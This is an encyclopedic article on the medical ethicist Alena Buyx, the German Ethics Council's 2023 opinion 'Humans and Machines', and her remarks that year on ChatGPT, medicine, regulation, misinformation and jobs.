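# Alena Buyx on ChatGPT and generative AI in 2023

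## Alena Buyx, the German Ethics Council and a report begun before ChatGPT

Alena Buyx is a German medical ethicist. In 2023 she was professor of ethics of medicine and health technologies at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), where she directed the Institute of History and Ethics in Medicine. She also chaired the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat), the independent expert body that advises Germany's parliament and government on ethical questions. On 20 March 2023 the council published a long report, "Humans and Machines – Challenges of Artificial Intelligence" (the Opinion), after more than two years of work. The American company OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT less than four months earlier, so much of the public was still new to the subject when Buyx presented the report.

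### The council and its chair

Buyx studied medicine, philosophy and sociology, and joined the council in 2016. Its members elected her chair in May 2020, and she held the post until her second term on the council ended in April 2024. She became widely known during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the council advised on vaccination and immunity certificates.

The council works under the Ethics Council Act, a federal law of 2007. Its 26 seats go to physicians, scientists, lawyers, philosophers, theologians and others. The President of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, appoints the members, half of them proposed by the Bundestag and half by the federal government. Members may serve up to two four-year terms and may not sit in a parliament or government at the same time. Deutscher Ethikrat's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2023* (2024), describes the council's task as preparing opinions and recommendations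 for political and legislative action. The opinions are not binding, and the council has no authority over companies that build or sell AI.

Council members draft opinions in working groups and discuss them in monthly plenary meetings. Judith Simon, a professor of ethics in information technology at the University of Hamburg, was spokesperson of the group that prepared the Opinion. Her deputy was the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, who was also deputy chair of the council. Buyx answered for the Opinion as chair, but its wording is the council's and is weak evidence of what she would have written alone. The council examined medicine, schools, public communication and public administration, and only medicine is her speciality.

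### What ChatGPT changed, and what the council added late

ChatGPT is a program that answers typed requests in fluent prose. It can draft an essay, summarise a long document, write computer code, imitate a poem or converse about almost any topic. Albrecht explained the technology for the Bundestag's office of technology assessment in *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (2023). OpenAI first trained the underlying model on enormous quantities of text, which set its 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. People then rated its answers, and the company used their feedback to tune the model for dialogue. The 2023 version often got facts wrong, and its polished language and lack of references made the errors hard to spot.

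OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. A million people signed up within five days, and by early February 2023 it reportedly had 100 million monthly users, a mark Instagram had taken two and a half years to reach. In Germany, Albrecht records, politicians delivered speeches written by ChatGPT in the state parliaments of Baden-Württemberg, Schleswig-Holstein and Hamburg between mid-December and the start of February. It emerged only afterwards that the chatbot had also written a reply to a Bundestag member's written question. Schools and universities argued over which examinations a student could now pass with almost no work. Anyone with a browser could try ChatGPT, whereas earlier AI had mostly operated out of sight, in credit checks or the ranking of search results.

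In her editorial for the council's newsletter, Deutscher Ethikrat (2023), Buyx wrote that the growing importance of AI had long been clear, but that she had not expected ChatGPT and similar tools to enter everyday life with such force.

The council had taken up the subject well before that, though its members date the beginning differently. Buyx's opening statement at the launch, *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“* (2023), traced the work to an October 2020 request from Wolfgang Schäuble, then President of the Bundestag. The full German text of the Opinion, Deutscher Ethikrat's *Mensch und Maschine* (2023), gives the same month. According to the council, Schäuble wanted a broad ethical treatment of humans and machines to supplement the work of two parliamentary commissions, one on AI and one on vocational training. Simon's slides from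 December 2023, *KI Im Klassenzimmer*, instead date the request to March 2020, attribute it to parliamentary groups as well as to Schäuble, and put the start of the working group in August 2020.

Both dates could be right if the groups made a first approach in March and Schäuble followed with a formal request in October. That would explain why the working group existed two months before the request. This is conjecture, however. October is better supported as the date of the request itself, because the Opinion and the chair both give it and the annual report dates the start of work to the end of 2020.

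The later dates are not in dispute. The council held a public hearing with computer scientists on 25 February 2021. According to Simon, the content was finished in November 2022. ChatGPT appeared on the last day of that month, and the report was published on 20 March 2023. The published text nevertheless mentions ChatGPT in the summary and in the introduction, where the council cites the debates about it as a sign that a thorough examination of humans and machines is necessary. A paragraph in the technical chapter describes it as a dialogue system built on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and adds that its answers can pass for good student papers. The footnote there gives 10 February 2023 as the date the council last consulted OpenAI's web page. The chapter on schools also discusses homework that pupils have ChatGPT write.

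The council must have added these passages after the content was, by Simon's account, complete, since nobody could have written them before the end of November 2022. They are short, and the analysis does not depend on them. For schools, the council studied tutoring software, telepresence robots and automated classroom monitoring. For public administration, it studied systems that score people or forecast crimes. The Opinion does not separately discuss generative AI, the class of systems that produce text, images, sound, video or code on request. So when Buyx drew on the Opinion to discuss ChatGPT in 2023, she was applying a general test that the council had designed with almost no consideration of that technology.

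### Two senses of authorship

The test depends on the word authorship (*Autorschaft*), which is easily misunderstood in a discussion of text generators. The council uses it to mean the experience of regarding oneself and others as the originators of events and states of affairs, which is broader than the everyday sense of writing a text. A person acts in this sense when their behaviour has a purpose and they intend and control it. From this ability the council derives autonomy, the capacity to act on principles one has set for oneself. People who follow a tradition or obey an authority can still be authors of their actions if they can take a position towards it, whether by resisting or by giving way.

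The English summary of Deutscher Ethikrat's *Humans and Machines* (2023) extends the idea from single actions to a whole life. People have authorship over their own lives, and freedom and responsibility are its two interdependent aspects. In the council's view, machines lack authorship because they have no intentions. Their operations change the world, sometimes in complicated and flexible ways, but the people who develop, buy and use them remain responsible.

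In early 2023, the narrower, textual sense was in the news. Several scientific papers had listed ChatGPT as an author. Albrecht describes one case in which the preliminary version listed the chatbot but the published journal article did not. Teachers had a similar worry about homework.

A person can be an author in the wide sense without having written the text. A landlord who has ChatGPT write an eviction notice, then reads and posts it, has not written the text but is still the author of the eviction and has to answer for it. When Buyx demanded at the launch that AI expand human authorship, she was using the council's wide sense. Her demand does not imply that people must write their own texts, although in some settings, such as school, writing a text oneself may be part of becoming an author in the wide sense.

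### The expand-or-diminish test

The council's basic question is whether handing activities to machines expands or diminishes human authorship and the conditions for responsible action. The council answers it in three steps.

The first step is to establish what a person hands over to a machine. The council calls this handover delegation and treats it as a human decision, which an agency or company makes for reasons such as speed or cost. To keep track of who answers for the consequences, the council breaks responsibility into five parts: who is responsible (never the software), for what, towards whom, before which authority and under which norm.

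Replacement (*Ersetzung*) is a matter of degree, and medicine is the clearest example. *Mensch und Maschine* (2023), the council's flyer summarising the Opinion for general readers, describes a range from occasional support for a doctor, through constant assistance, to a system that takes over the doctor's role largely or completely. The council rules out complete replacement wherever an activity can't achieve its purpose without a personal encounter. Short of that limit, the degree of replacement alone does not decide whether a use is acceptable, because even a tool that takes over one step can do harm, and one that takes over many can be a relief.

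The council judges technology by its effect on people's scope for action. It insists on assessing that effect separately for each group, because the person who makes a decision and the person who has to live with it often fare differently. It describes three ways in which technology can narrow what people can do. People may become dependent on a system and vulnerable when it fails. They may adapt their behaviour to its settings, often without noticing. Or older ways of doing things may disappear, as when an everyday activity comes to require a smartphone. All three can happen without anyone deciding on them, whereas replacement requires a deliberate decision.

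The test has two weaknesses, and the council concedes the second. The first is that it gives no way to weigh one group's gain against another's loss. The council's request for particular attention to vulnerable and disadvantaged people gives some guidance, but two careful readers could still reach opposite verdicts on the same software. The second is that slow effects are hard to prove. The council says there is little data to support the fear that people gradually adjust their thinking to software, and evidence may arrive only when a change has become difficult to reverse. People can therefore be accused of exaggerating the danger if they warn early or of playing it down if they wait. The test is best understood as an ordered set of questions, which is flexible enough for ChatGPT but leaves much to the judgement of whoever applies it.

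### A worked example: software for a welfare claim

Suppose a city office decides on applications for housing support. Until now, an official has read each file, assessed the applicant's need and written the decision. The office now buys software that compares a new application with thousands of earlier ones and displays a recommendation to grant or refuse it.

The office has delegated the comparison of cases and a provisional assessment to the software. In the council's five-part scheme, the official and the office remain responsible for the decision, whether to the applicant, in court or under welfare law. The degree of replacement looks small because the official still decides, but it would be complete if the software sent out refusals that no one had examined. European data protection law already addresses that extreme by giving people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions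 based solely on automated processing.

The software saves the official time and may reveal patterns that no one could find by reading files one at a time. Applicants with ordinary circumstances may receive their money sooner. Those with unusual circumstances can lose out, because the recommendation reflects how a statistical group fared and may miss what sets their household apart. If earlier decisions were unfair to some groups, the software can repeat that unfairness while appearing neutral, a danger that Simon stressed at the launch. She also said that nobody has shown that such systems routinely produce better decisions.

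People often trust an algorithm's output more than human judgement, a tendency known as automation bias. The council warns that this tendency can gradually turn a system that on paper only supports officials into the real decision-maker. Officials who accept recommendations for years may also lose the ability to assess a case without them, which is known as deskilling. As possible safeguards, the council mentions a warning notice and a duty on officials to justify explicitly why they adopt a recommendation. Having to give a justification forces officials to look at the case afresh, but it also takes up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

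Both senses of authorship are present in this office. An official who types every word of a refusal but passes on the software's recommendation has written the text but given up much of the authorship that concerns the council. With ChatGPT, an official can instead examine the file, reach a decision and have the chatbot draft the letter. The official remains the author of the decision, as long as they check that the letter gives the actual reasons.

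## What Buyx said at the launch on 20 March 2023

According to the annual report of Deutscher Ethikrat, the launch took place in the Federal Press Conference building in Berlin, with Simon and Nida-Rümelin beside Buyx. She spoke twice, first to introduce the new report as a whole and later on medicine. The council published the prepared texts with the customary note that the spoken word takes precedence, and corrected them a week later. These texts carry Buyx's name, though she may have departed from them when she spoke.

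### From ChatGPT to older algorithms

Buyx opened with one sentence on ChatGPT, saying that the broad use of AI had reached everyday life and public debate by November 2022 at the latest, when the chatbot became widely known. She then said that people had been living with machine learning, software that derives its rules from data, for much longer. Such software could diagnose cancer or help pupils practise English vocabulary, but it could also determine who receives certain welfare benefits and influence how people behave on social media. These four examples match the four fields of the Opinion, and none of them depends on AI that generates text. She added that AI now reaches nearly everyone, whether or not they realise it.

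Buyx used ChatGPT as an occasion to talk about AI, but did not judge the chatbot that day. In its flyer for the launch, which was lighter in tone, Deutscher Ethikrat described the chatbot's texts as partly impressive and partly absurd, and said its poetic gifts could still improve. In August, in the editorial of the council's *Infobrief* (2023), Buyx called the new tools' abilities fascinating and somewhat uncanny.

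At the launch she then turned to the report's underlying question of what happens when people hand over to machines activities that only humans used to perform, and how this changes the options of others, especially those subject to someone else's decisions. She answered with two demands. The use of AI must expand human flourishing, authorship and scope for action, not diminish them, and AI must not replace humans. The first demand turns the council's expand-or-diminish test into an instruction. The second is blunter than the test, which treats replacement as a matter of degree.

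### What "AI must not replace humans" forbids

Buyx did not mean the sentence literally. Read that way, it would rule out many things that nobody minds, such as a pocket calculator replacing a clerk doing sums. She told the journalists that the two demands sounded like simple ethical rules but were "anything but trivial". Wherever AI has influence, from the consulting room to the government office, she said, one has to look closely at how far it replaces people and at whom it affects, how and how much. She said the council had done this for many concrete examples over 300 pages.

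Buyx's German phrase *den Menschen* ("the human being") is singular and can refer to people in general or to the person in a particular role, such as the doctor or the teacher. Given what she went on to say about medicine, her sentence makes most sense as a rule about roles. On this reading, a clinic may give a machine any of a doctor's tasks if this benefits the patient, but a person must still fill the role of doctor.

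Four days later, Armin Grunwald, a council member at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, insisted in Helmholtz's *KIT Expert on Current Topic of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that people continue to have "the final word". He also saw varied potential for AI to improve the basis for human decisions, for example by evaluating data and preparing the decision. His rule about the final word is easier to apply than Buyx's formula because one can check who signs. But once automation bias has set in, a signature is weak evidence that a person made the decision, so Buyx's questions about degree and the people affected remain necessary.

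### The medical cases

Buyx's second statement was about medicine. She began with research, where she said AI can search large databases and help predict individual illnesses, the spread of a virus or the structure of complex molecules. In patient care, she said, developers were increasingly building tools for diagnosis and treatment, for instance for breast and prostate cancer.

In the English summary of the Opinion, Deutscher Ethikrat classes such tools as replacement on a small to medium scale. The software analyses laboratory values, processes images and searches patient records to support a decision. If it marks a suspicious area on a mammogram, for example, the radiologist looks again, orders a biopsy and explains the result. The software has taken over part of the search. The patient may get an earlier diagnosis and, if the software spares the radiologist some routine work, a longer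 conversation. This arrangement is consistent with Buyx's rule.

Buyx said that AI applications that demonstrably outperform conventional treatment should be available to all relevant groups of patients. The council also wants them added to clinical training quickly. A hospital that withheld such a tool to protect its doctors' traditional tasks would go against these recommendations.

Buyx also stressed the need to avoid deskilling. The council wants doctors to keep both their theoretical knowledge and their hands-on experience, and it recommends targeted further training. It relies on doctors to check whether a machine's suggestion is plausible, but doctors who let software read every scan for ten years may lose the skill to do so. A good tool makes this more likely than a poor one because doctors have fewer occasions to overrule it. Buyx gave no figures on how fast such skills fade, and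 without them nobody can tell how much training would be enough.

The rule is harder to maintain in psychotherapy. Buyx called psychotherapy one of the few areas of medicine where AI systems at least suggest the extensive or even complete replacement of professionals, which leaves open whether an app really does a therapist's work. According to the council's summary, systems have already replaced professionals in some cases, "at least de facto". This more definite wording fits the case of someone who uses an app and sees no therapist.

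Most of these tools are screen-based apps and are often free. The council acknowledges that they may lead people into therapy who would otherwise start too late or not at all. It worries about poor quality control, weak privacy protection and users becoming emotionally attached to the app. Experts also disagree about whether wider use would further reduce the number of licensed therapists. Whether such an app expands or diminishes a person's options depends on what they would have had without it, so it may be a gain for someone on a long waiting list but is probably a loss for someone with a good therapist. None of the council's nine medical recommendations singles out psychotherapy, even though this is the area of medicine where AI had come closest to completely replacing professionals.

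Buyx said that completely replacing doctors with an AI system endangers patients' welfare, and that the acute shortage of staff in some areas of care does not justify it. The council reasons that complex treatment requires a personal counterpart who may receive more and more technical support but remains responsible for planning, carrying out and overseeing the treatment. Patients still need such a person when staff are scarce. The council adds that greater use of AI must not lead to staff cuts or further devalue the conversation between doctor and patient. That would stop a hospital from installing software to cover a shortage and then deciding not to fill the vacant posts.

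Buyx compares the machine with a doctor, so her argument is weakest for a patient whose realistic alternative is no doctor at all. She could reply that accepting the substitute would make the shortage of doctors permanent, or that one overworked doctor using the same software could treat more people safely. Both replies are plausible, but they are predictions about health systems, and she offered no evidence for either at the launch. The council's recommendations could also conflict with each other if trials one day showed that fully automated care was better than care by doctors, because the council demands access to superior applications but refuses to remove the doctor.

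### The short "no" to strong machine intelligence

Buyx ended her opening statement with the report's philosophical questions. She asked whether there could be a strong, independent machine intelligence equal to that of humans, and whether machines, including future ones, could act with intention in the full sense. She said the short answer was no and left the longer one to Nida-Rümelin.

The Opinion distinguishes between narrow, broad and strong AI. Narrow AI simulates human abilities in a single domain and broad AI does so across several, a difference the council regards as gradual. Strong AI would go beyond even a perfect simulation and have mental states, insight and emotions, so a machine could match people at every task without being strong AI.

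Speaking after Buyx, Nida-Rümelin began with a passage on intention from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Grammar*. Wittgenstein argued that no process observed from outside could be an intention, because an intention must contain the thing intended, whereas an observed process is complete in itself. A traveller's intention to catch a train, for example, is about a train that has not yet arrived. The currents in a computer chip refer to nothing beyond themselves, so watching what a machine does cannot establish that it intends something.

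Nida-Rümelin then said that people can widen their options with digital tools but cannot delegate their responsibility to machines or share it with them. He opposed both the idea that a human being is an especially advanced machine and the idea that AI is a kind of person. He also tied human reason to the living body, which he regards as part of a person's identity. The council develops this point in the Opinion, arguing that perception, feeling and relationships with others start from the body, and that the body makes possible actions that nobody could produce by conscious planning and calculation alone. It concludes from this that thinking as such cannot be simulated.

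The opposing view, functionalism, defines a mental state by the role it plays in a system, so a computer could in principle have one. The council cites John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment against this view. In it, a person answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions without knowing the language. Functionalists have long replied that the understanding might belong to the whole system rather than to the person inside. They can also object that Wittgenstein's point applies equally to brain tissue, which is just as complete in itself as a chip when observed from outside, yet people have intentions. The argument from intention therefore needs support from the argument about the body, which is more disputed.

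Buyx said that AI *must not* replace humans. In the German Ethics Council's press release (2023), Nida-Rümelin said that it *cannot* replace human intelligence, responsibility or judgement. Buyx's prohibition still has a purpose if Nida-Rümelin is right, because a hospital could put software in a doctor's post even though the software could not take on the doctor's responsibility. The patient would then have nobody at the bedside who answers for the treatment.

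The council also wrote that its account of embodied reason implies a limit to how far AI can be developed, and that there is no technical substitute for human judgement. Insofar as these claims are forecasts of performance, later progress in AI counts against them. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad with written proofs, enough for a gold medal. Finding such a proof takes more than following the rules of deduction, because nobody knows beforehand which route will work. Machines without a body can also learn to control one. Google DeepMind's RT-2, a July 2023 model trained on web text and images as well as robot data, turned camera images and typed instructions into the movements of a robot arm.

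Neither result shows that a machine means anything by what it does, feels anything or could be accountable for a mistake. Those parts of Buyx's "no" are conceptual, and they would depend on the arguments about functionalism even if machines outperformed people at every task. The next model therefore can't refute her answer, but her answer is also of very little use for predicting what that model can do.

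The council was more cautious than its chair. In the Opinion, it said only that the AI systems "that exist to date, at least" lack understanding and intentionality, and it considered it questionable whether complex machines could ever have the kind of reason humans have. Nida-Rümelin wrote in his launch text that the features of human reason cannot be transferred to machines, but in the August newsletter of Deutscher Ethikrat his wording was that they cannot be transferred "without further ado". Buyx stayed closer to the firmer version. In her editorial, she asked what still distinguishes humans from machines when their texts are so alike, and answered, "A great deal!"

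### Platforms and democracy

Buyx devoted one sentence of her opening statement to politics, saying the council was worried that the information and communication that algorithms convey on digital platforms and social media affect the structure of democratic legitimacy. She again left the details to Nida-Rümelin. He explained that platforms earn money from advertising and want users to stay as long as possible, so they personalise what they show. The selection seems objective to users, although it reflects their own earlier behaviour, and the range of information and opinion narrows.

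The council gives an example of how selection affects politicians as well as users. When Facebook changed its criteria so that posts which provoked vehement reactions spread further, many political communications teams adjusted the tone of their posts. The algorithm only decided who would see the posts, but it still influenced how people wrote them. At the launch, Buyx was worried about this kind of sorting. She addressed the separate problem of machine-generated text later in the year.

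Nida-Rümelin told the press conference that researchers disagree about how far digital communication endangers democracy. He nevertheless asked whether society should let private companies decide what to delete or promote, and whether it needs an alternative platform under public responsibility. Germany's country portal reported in *AI* (2023) that he clarified that public-law foundations could run such a platform without significant state influence, and that it should not be confused with public broadcasting.

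### How the press carried the message

The council's German press release (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2023) gave a shorter version of Buyx's remarks. It quoted her two demands and her description of them as "fundamental rules" for the ethical evaluation of AI. The quotation left out her warning that they were anything but trivial, though the release later explains that any assessment has to consider the context and the people involved.

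The news agency dpa began its report, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star carried as *German Ethics Council*, by saying that the council had called for "strict limits" on the use of AI. Buyx's prepared statements contain no such phrase, and her demand that patients have access to superior AI treatments suggests the opposite. dpa also reported that the council encourages AI in medicine because it could ease staff shortages and make diagnoses more precise. That is compatible with what Buyx said about shortages, since relieving doctors is different from doing without them. But dpa left out the second half of her statement on shortages, and a reader could easily have concluded that the council saw AI as a remedy for missing staff.

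The trade magazine Computer & Automation narrowed Buyx's rule in its headline, *AI must not replace human decisions*, which corresponds to one of the council's general recommendations. That wording fits the welfare office better than psychotherapy, where the main concern is whether anyone is there to listen.

Commentators took up the Opinion within days, and the press digest Perlentaucher's *Ethikrat* summarises their views. On 21 March Andrian Kreye of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* took its message to be that AI must remain a tool under human control. This fairly summarises what the council asks of those who use AI, but covers little about the people affected by its use.

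Perlentaucher's digest contrasts the columnist Sascha Lobo with Björn Hayer, who wrote in the *Frankfurter Rundschau* and, "unlike" Lobo, trusted humans far more than machines. This suggests that Lobo thought the council underrated the technology, though the entry does not give his reasons. As a prediction of what machines would be able to do, that view has held up better than the council's talk of limits. It would not by itself answer Buyx's rule, because however capable a machine is, it remains an open question who is responsible for its work.

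Hayer welcomed the Opinion as the heritage of the Enlightenment. Citing the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, Hayer argued that AI should extend human action, for example by analysing large amounts of data. Simon had given the journalists a harder example of data analysis at the launch. Even if software predicts with 99 per cent probability that someone will commit a crime, she said, nobody can know whether that person belongs to the remaining one per cent.

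## Regulation, misinformation and jobs: Buyx's remarks from May to November 2023

Two days after the council's launch, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months (Spies, 2023, *Tech Experts Are Calling for an AI Moratorium*). GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, was little more than a week old. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, and outside experts were to audit compliance. Early signatories included Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

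At the end of March the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. The authority saw no legal basis for collecting personal data on such a scale to train the model, and it objected that OpenAI did not check users' ages. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after explaining its use of data more fully, giving people a way to object and adding an age check.

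On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Graphic News' *Experten der Künstlichen Intelligenz warnen vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2023) gives the text, which ranks "the risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. About 350 people signed it, including the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

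### The interviews on ntv and ZDF

Buyx discussed the developers' warnings on "ntv Frühstart", an interview programme on the news channel ntv, and on "Berlin direkt", the Sunday political magazine of the public broadcaster ZDF. Her institute's summary of both appearances, in TUM's *Discussion about Artificial Intelligence*, gives no dates and does not name the warning. It mentions a recent appeal by developers and scientists, including "the CEO of ChatGPT", who must be Altman. Altman signed the statement of 30 May but not the letter of March, so the interviews probably took place in early June. The first Sunday after the statement was 4 June.

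The summary paraphrases Buyx throughout, so it is good evidence of what she discussed but weak evidence of her wording. The English version also once calls her "he", apparently through a translation error. According to the summary, she said that AI offers great opportunities and carries various risks, and that societies must shape it. She said the developers' vehement warnings could be a wake-up call about major challenges that already exist. She reminded viewers that a legal framework exists and that work on new rules was under way. In her view, everyone involved should work together to identify red lines, changes in the labour market needed foresight, and society had to contain dangerous applications and increasingly powerful misinformation. She said politicians and the public should demand all this from the large companies.

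The statement was about extinction, a word that does not occur in the summary. Buyx apparently used a warning about the future to draw attention to existing problems. Others criticized the warning more harshly. Science Media Center's *Regulierung von KI* records a press briefing from the week before the European Parliament voted on its position on the AI Act, the European Union's planned law on AI. There, Matthias Kettemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, called the talk of extinction scaremongering. He argued that hypothetical risks were drawing attention away from smaller existing ones, such as biased software, which legislators could address. The moderator also relayed a suspicion that big companies issued such warnings to protect their markets from smaller rivals.

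That suspicion does not explain why academics signed. In an interview with Heil in *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?*, Karl von Wendt points to the prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the last of whom had warned of uncontrollable AI for years. Kettemann said that the danger did not exist as of June 2023, which leaves open what later systems might do. An advantage of Buyx's "wake-up call" is that it does not depend on who is right about extinction. But it leaves her without an answer to someone who thinks extinction is the main problem, because planning for the labour market and containing fake news would do little to prevent it.

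The summary gives two examples of her red lines, and neither marks a clear limit. The first is the rule from the launch that AI should not replace humans, but the council itself treats replacement as a matter of degree, so the rule leaves open where to stop. The second is the demand that changes in the labour market be designed with foresight, which is a task for governments and employers rather than a limit. In the same spring, her TUM colleague Urs Gasser, a specialist in technology governance, gave autonomous weapons as a clearer example in TUM's *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023).

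The institute also writes that AI is developing rapidly and "to a certain extent, on its own". If Buyx said this, she probably meant that the software derives its rules from data. A stronger reading of the phrase would conflict with the council's view that people remain responsible for what machines do.

### An "immature technology": the TUM release of June 2023

Buyx's own words are available from 21 June, when TUM published *ChatGPT in robotics* (2023), a press release for a robotics fair in Munich. It also includes remarks by three engineers and by Altman, who had visited TUM at the end of May. Altman called ChatGPT a "reasoning machine" and the most useful tool humanity had ever created, and compared its arrival to that of the iPhone or even the internet.

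Reinhard Heckel, professor of machine learning, was the most enthusiastic of the engineers. He used Copilot, a programming assistant, to write routine code, which left him more time for the interesting parts. He also tried out titles for papers on ChatGPT and sometimes used it to begin the writing. He thought its image recognition was good enough for blind people to use it to learn what their surroundings look like. But he said that cutting an onion was now harder for a robot than dealing with text. He concluded that the advantages outweighed the drawbacks.

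Klaus Diepold, professor of data processing, explained that a program can learn to design chairs from a great many pictures, but there are far fewer examples of robot grippers, which must also meet physical requirements such as rigidity. A doctoral candidate, Lucca Sacchetto, was working on a design generator based on OpenAI's image program. Safety is a further obstacle, because a robot that hands a glass of water to a nursing home resident can't be allowed even one mistake. Diepold called ChatGPT, by contrast, "a nice linguistic toy" that did no visible damage for the moment. He found its texts eloquent but not intelligent, like a politician's speech that sounds fine without being true. In one piece of student homework written with ChatGPT, every reference was wrong. Alin Albu-Schaeffer, who works on sensor-based robots, added that talking is not enough and that AI has to interact with the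 physical world.

Diepold's point about false references is fair for the 2023 chatbot. His remark has held up badly as a general judgment of language models' intelligence, since such models wrote olympiad proofs two years later.

Buyx belonged to a TUM task force of around 20 professors on the opportunities and risks of generative AI. She said, "A still immature technology has been unleashed on the world, in a sense." The release repeats the quote as a subheading without "in a sense", which makes her sound more alarmed than she was. She added that there was now a rush to make technical, ethical, social and regulatory recommendations for the coming legal rules.

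Judith Simon was blunter about who had unleashed the technology. *KI ist ein sehr konservatives Instrument* (2023), an interview with her in the foreign policy magazine *Internationale Politik*, states in its introduction that companies throw immature technologies onto the market without considering the new problems that arise.

Buyx also wanted to find out where the technology could help. She said that some American hospitals already used social bots, in controlled and supervised settings, to interview patients in detail before they went home and to answer all their questions. In biotechnology, researchers used generative AI to analyse how proteins fold and to develop molecules for cancer drugs. The hospital example fits less easily with the council's aim of protecting conversations between medical staff and patients. Patients who would otherwise leave with a leaflet benefit from a bot that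 can answer questions at length, but they lose something if the hospital then shortens their talk with the nurse.

Her main claim was that societies obviously had the right to shape how people use and regulate generative AI. The training data, she said, "ultimately come from all of us", and companies had collected them and used them for technologies that would soon permeate everyone's world. The public's contribution of data might justify payment or a right to object, but this reason would lose its force for a model trained on licensed or artificial data. The better reason for legislation is that everyone has to live with the results. It applies wherever the data come from, and democracies already regulate cars and medicines on the same ground. Altman promised in Munich to "regulate his software responsibly", but Buyx's argument implies that even a sincere promise would not remove society's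 right to decide.

Buyx also took part in a discussion with a Pepper robot running ChatGPT. *Robots and artificial intelligence*, an item from TUM's robotics institute, MIRMI, lists the other guests as the science journalist Ranga Yogeshwar, the AI entrepreneur Dagmar Schuller and Bavaria's digital minister, Judith Gerlach. The item is undated, but ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and Gerlach left that ministry in November 2023, so the discussion took place between those dates.

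### Jobs

Buyx's only known request about work was that politicians and employers plan ahead for changes in the labour market. She could draw little on this subject from the council's Opinion, because it covers the people who work in its four fields but not employment as a whole.

Heckel's account of programming shows why the demand is reasonable but hard to meet. Software took over his routine code and left him the work he enjoyed, which by the council's test expands his scope for action. A beginner whom a company would have hired to write that code may fare worse, and would also lose the practice through which programmers gain experience. Altman told his Munich audience that young people starting technology careers had better opportunities than at any time in the past 15 years. The release contains no figures to support this, and he had an obvious interest in saying it.

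Foresight could mean retraining workers, introducing AI more slowly or banning dismissals. The council had chosen the last of these for medicine when it said that AI must not lead to staff cuts. Buyx is not reported to have extended that rule to other occupations. Extending it would be difficult because a hospital short of nurses can use all the time that software saves, while a translation agency with a fixed number of orders may need fewer translators.

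### Misinformation and deepfakes

At the launch Buyx had worried about platforms that sort what people write. By June she was also warning of misinformation as a separate danger of AI. ChatGPT can spread falsehoods that nobody intended, like the invented references in the student homework. It also lets people who want to deceive produce convincing text cheaply, in as many variants as they like. Gasser had made a similar point in April, when he complained that the pause letter, which focused on GPT-4's successors, drew attention away from the misinformation and bias that ChatGPT was already reproducing on a larger scale.

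MCML's *Our PI Alena Buyx on RBB* (2023), a 23 November item from the Munich Center for Machine Learning, reports that Buyx appeared on "Studio 3 – Live aus Babelsberg", a programme of the regional broadcaster RBB. It lists ChatGPT and deepfakes among the topics. Deepfakes are synthetic images, videos or recordings that show real people doing or saying things they never did. A later version of the item, MCML's *Alena Buyx on RBB* (2023), mentions triage (choosing whom to treat first when resources are short) and AI's growing influence. Neither version quotes Buyx or reports what she thought of deepfakes.

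After she had left the council, Buyx proposed a remedy in a public lecture in Heilbronn. TUM Campus Heilbronn's *Artificial intelligence* quotes her: "We need transparency and mandatory labeling for AI." Labels help when the producer is honest. A newspaper can mark a generated illustration so that readers know what it is, and a company can build a hidden mark into everything its program produces. But a forger will leave off the label and may use a program that adds no mark. Once most honest producers use labels, an unlabelled forgery could look more trustworthy than before.

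The council's recommendations on platforms, printed in the August newsletter of the Deutscher Ethikrat, address how content is distributed, so they do not depend on the forger's cooperation. The council wants the law to specify how platforms must explain their selection and moderation of posts, and it wants outsiders to check the explanations. It considers voluntary measures insufficient, especially non-binding reviews by boards that the companies appoint. It found that the Digital Services Act, the European law on online platforms, made a start but did not go far enough. These recommendations make Buyx's demand that politicians hold the large companies to account somewhat more specific. However, they were not written with deepfakes in mind, and requiring a platform to explain how it selects posts does not by itself stop a forged video from spreading.

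### Regulation rather than bans?

In her August editorial, Buyx called the new tools fascinating and somewhat uncanny, and wrote that it is wise to pause (*innehalten*) and think thoroughly when technology arouses such mixed feelings. She did not mention stopping the training of models. She added that the council had done this kind of thinking, and that generative AI was only one of many forms of AI it had considered. A month later she lectured at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria. According to the abstract in ISTA's *Between hope and hype* (2023), the public debate was full of "doom scenarios" and utopian visions, and ought to draw on the work that ethicists had long been doing on AI.

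What Buyx asked for in 2023 suggests that she preferred regulation to bans, but this is an inference. Neither the summary of her interviews nor the TUM release mentions the pause letter. The clearest statement is in the university's report on her later lecture in Heilbronn, which describes bans as "absolute nonsense". The report does not put these words in quotation marks, so they may be a paraphrase. They can't refer to every ban, because the same report describes the EU's ban on the facial monitoring of pupils as fortunate. Buyx more likely objected to banning AI as such.

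She gave two reasons in Heilbronn. She said Europe has to keep up technologically because only then can it insist on common global minimum standards. She also said AI is a dual-use technology "like nuclear power", so a ban would prevent the good uses too. As an example, she said the algorithm that can cure cancer can also develop 40,000 toxic bioweapons in six hours. The figure matches an experiment published in 2022, in which a drug-discovery program proposed 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents. The molecules were chemical rather than biological agents, and nobody made them. The comparison with nuclear power supports her conclusion less clearly than she implied, because states control nuclear technology with outright prohibitions as well as licences and inspections, and Germany had closed its last reactors in April 2023.

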